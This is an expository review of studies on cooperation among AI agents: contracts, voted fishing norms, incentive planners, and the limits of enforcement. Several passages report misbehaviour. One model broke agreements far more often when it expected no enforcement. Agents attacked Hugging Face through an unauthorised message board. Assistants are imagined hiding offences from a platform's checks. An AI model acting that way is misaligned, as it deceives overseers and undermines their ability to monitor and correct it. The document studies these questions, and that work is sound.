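On boards where one agent could finish alone and the other needed help, the list of payments raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. The weaker agent's gain may depend on the stronger one bargaining badly, since a shrewder negotiator could have demanded something in return. The terms were more lopsided when contracts transferred points instead of paying for squares. On 39% of these boards, only one agent was to receive anything for the other's success. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

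The agents in this study wrote their own terms but didn't enforce them. The researchers' program moved the chips, and an agent that couldn't make a payment it had agreed to under the list scored zero. The experiment is best read as evidence that models can use a system for enforcing agreements if someone else provides it.

### Norms that agents vote on

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) left more of the enforcement to the agents. Their agents also fished from a shared lake, but nobody told them how their actions led to payoffs. In each round, an agent decided how hard to fish, saw how some of the others were doing, and could punish one of them at some loss to itself. The agents then proposed rules in ordinary language and voted for one, which everyone saw in the next round. No program applied the rule,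 so it took effect only if agents chose to follow it or punish those who didn't. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the lake collapsed or an agent starved.

To find out what kept the groups going, the researchers removed parts of this arrangement. Groups with neither the vote nor information about others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Adding only the information, which let agents imitate those who were doing well, made little difference: those groups lasted 17.6 rounds. Groups with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds. Among groups that started with selfish attitudes, those with only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds, and the vote alone sometimes worked better than the vote and imitation together. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this was because agents copied neighbours who did well for a while by overfishing.

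An explicit shared rule thus helped more than learning from one another's results. This is evidence against relying on experience alone, at least when overfishing brings gains at first and harm later. The rule didn't help every model, though. With only the vote, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, about half as long as groups of the other models tested.

Groups in this simulation could cooperate and still die out. When the fish grew back quickly, some groups that started with altruistic attitudes took too little and starved. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to settle on cautious rules and last about 30 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its rules and often reached the 50-round limit. A group has to revise its norms as well as agree on them. The fishers in Huang and colleagues' study had the same trouble with their contracts.

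The agents chose the content of the rules, but the researchers had given them the vote and the power to punish. Together with the negotiated contracts, this shows that current models can work out the details of an institution when people have set its basic structure. Neither study tested whether agents would set up the vote or the court themselves.

### When the support is withdrawn

If agents get used to cooperating, a designer might hope to remove the mechanism later. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested this with two simple learners and a planning agent that could give either of them extra rewards or penalties. The planner calculated how its incentives would change the learners' next updates and chose those that would raise the learners' total payoff. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another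 4,000. The table shows the chance that both learners cooperated at the end.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In their Stag Hunt, a player gets 3 points if both players cooperate, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + q, so cooperating is better when q is above 1/2. The learners started with a 0.25 probability of cooperating and, without the planner, would have ended up always defecting. The planner raised that probability above 1/2, and from there their own payoffs kept them cooperating.

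A Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold, so the learners went back to defecting after the planner stopped. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but worst when both defect. One or both learners in this game began to defect again after the planner stopped, and the results varied widely between runs.

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers switched off the planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it had been intervening very little just before. Once defection had become rare, the planner could keep the learners cooperating with penalties it hardly ever had to impose. Its low activity was therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the same may be true of a regulator that seldom fines anyone.

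These learners were far simpler than a language model, with a single adjustable number each and no memory of earlier rounds. In a newer test, Gupta and colleagues also used simple rule-based agents in their lake simulation before turning to language models. When they switched off punishment after round 15, cooperation declined quickly and the lake emptied sooner than when punishment continued, even though the agents had been copying one another's successful habits all along.

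Both results suggest that a designer should ask whether cooperation would be an equilibrium without the support. Built-in motives can make it one. As an earlier section showed, a strong enough dislike of being ahead turns the restaurant game into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation can sustain itself. With the values used there, an assistant should cooperate if it thinks its partner will do so at least 8 times in 9. If temporary incentives raised cooperation above that level, cooperation could in principle continue after they ended. The incentives would have to resume whenever enough new assistants arrived without the motive.

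### Agents that an institution can't watch or punish

The most serious objection to relying on institutions is that they bind only agents they can observe and sanction. Suppose a booking platform can penalise an assistant only by taking its 20-point deposit. If an assistant gains 1 point by secretly keeping a spare table, the platform deters it by catching more than 5% of offences. If the assistant finds a scheme worth 5 points, the platform has to catch more than 25%. A more capable assistant is likely to find more profitable schemes and hide them better, so the platform has to catch a larger share of offences that are harder to detect.

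Poor information weakens an institution even when nobody is hiding anything. When Baumann and colleagues' planner had to estimate the effects of its incentives from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61%. The planner also used about four times as much in rewards and penalties per round as when it didn't have to estimate those effects.

Agents also respond to whether they expect enforcement. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same agreements but varied what they told it about whether anyone would enforce them. In simple games without hidden effort, it broke the agreement 4% of the time when it expected enforcement and 27% when it didn't. In the fishing game, the rates were 51% and 85%. This was one model, but the comparison suggests that a system that can tell when nobody is checking would behave worse at those times.

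One reply is to prevent the offence instead of punishing it. The mediator in the marketplace study carried out both halves of a trade, so it did not have to catch cheats afterwards. This works only for actions that have to pass through the mediator. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used a message board that nobody had authorised.

A second reply is that enforcement and concern for others can partly substitute for each other. An assistant with a w of 0.4 doesn't care enough to cooperate without enforcement, but its temptation to defect falls from 1 point to 0.2 because it counts part of the other assistant's loss as its own. With the same deposit of 20 points, the platform has to catch only 1% of offences instead of 5%. Modest concern can therefore keep an institution effective against agents that are good at hiding their offences, provided the concern is real.

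It is hard to tell from an agent's cooperative behaviour why it cooperates. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may help another because it values the other's success, expects something in return, or happens to share the other's goal. These motives can produce the same behaviour for a long time before they lead to different behaviour. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern should continue when their interests conflict, while one that helps because they share a goal should stop.

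They propose experiments that separate the motives by changing one condition at a time. For example, a researcher can vary whether the agent being helped will learn who helped it. If the helper does less when its partner won't find out, it was at least partly expecting something in return. If it helps just as much, reciprocity is a poor explanation, though a shared goal might still account for the help.

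In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, an agent earns credits by completing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for computing, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses among packages that assign work and credits to itself and to another model. In one example, it starts with 9 credits and the other model with 20, and the other model won't learn about its choice. Perrault and Wilder report that different frontier models' behaviour arose from substantively different mechanisms. They also warn that changing a task's framing or an agent's role can dramatically change a current model's behaviour. Testing an assistant for concern in one setting would therefore give a platform little assurance about how it would behave in another.
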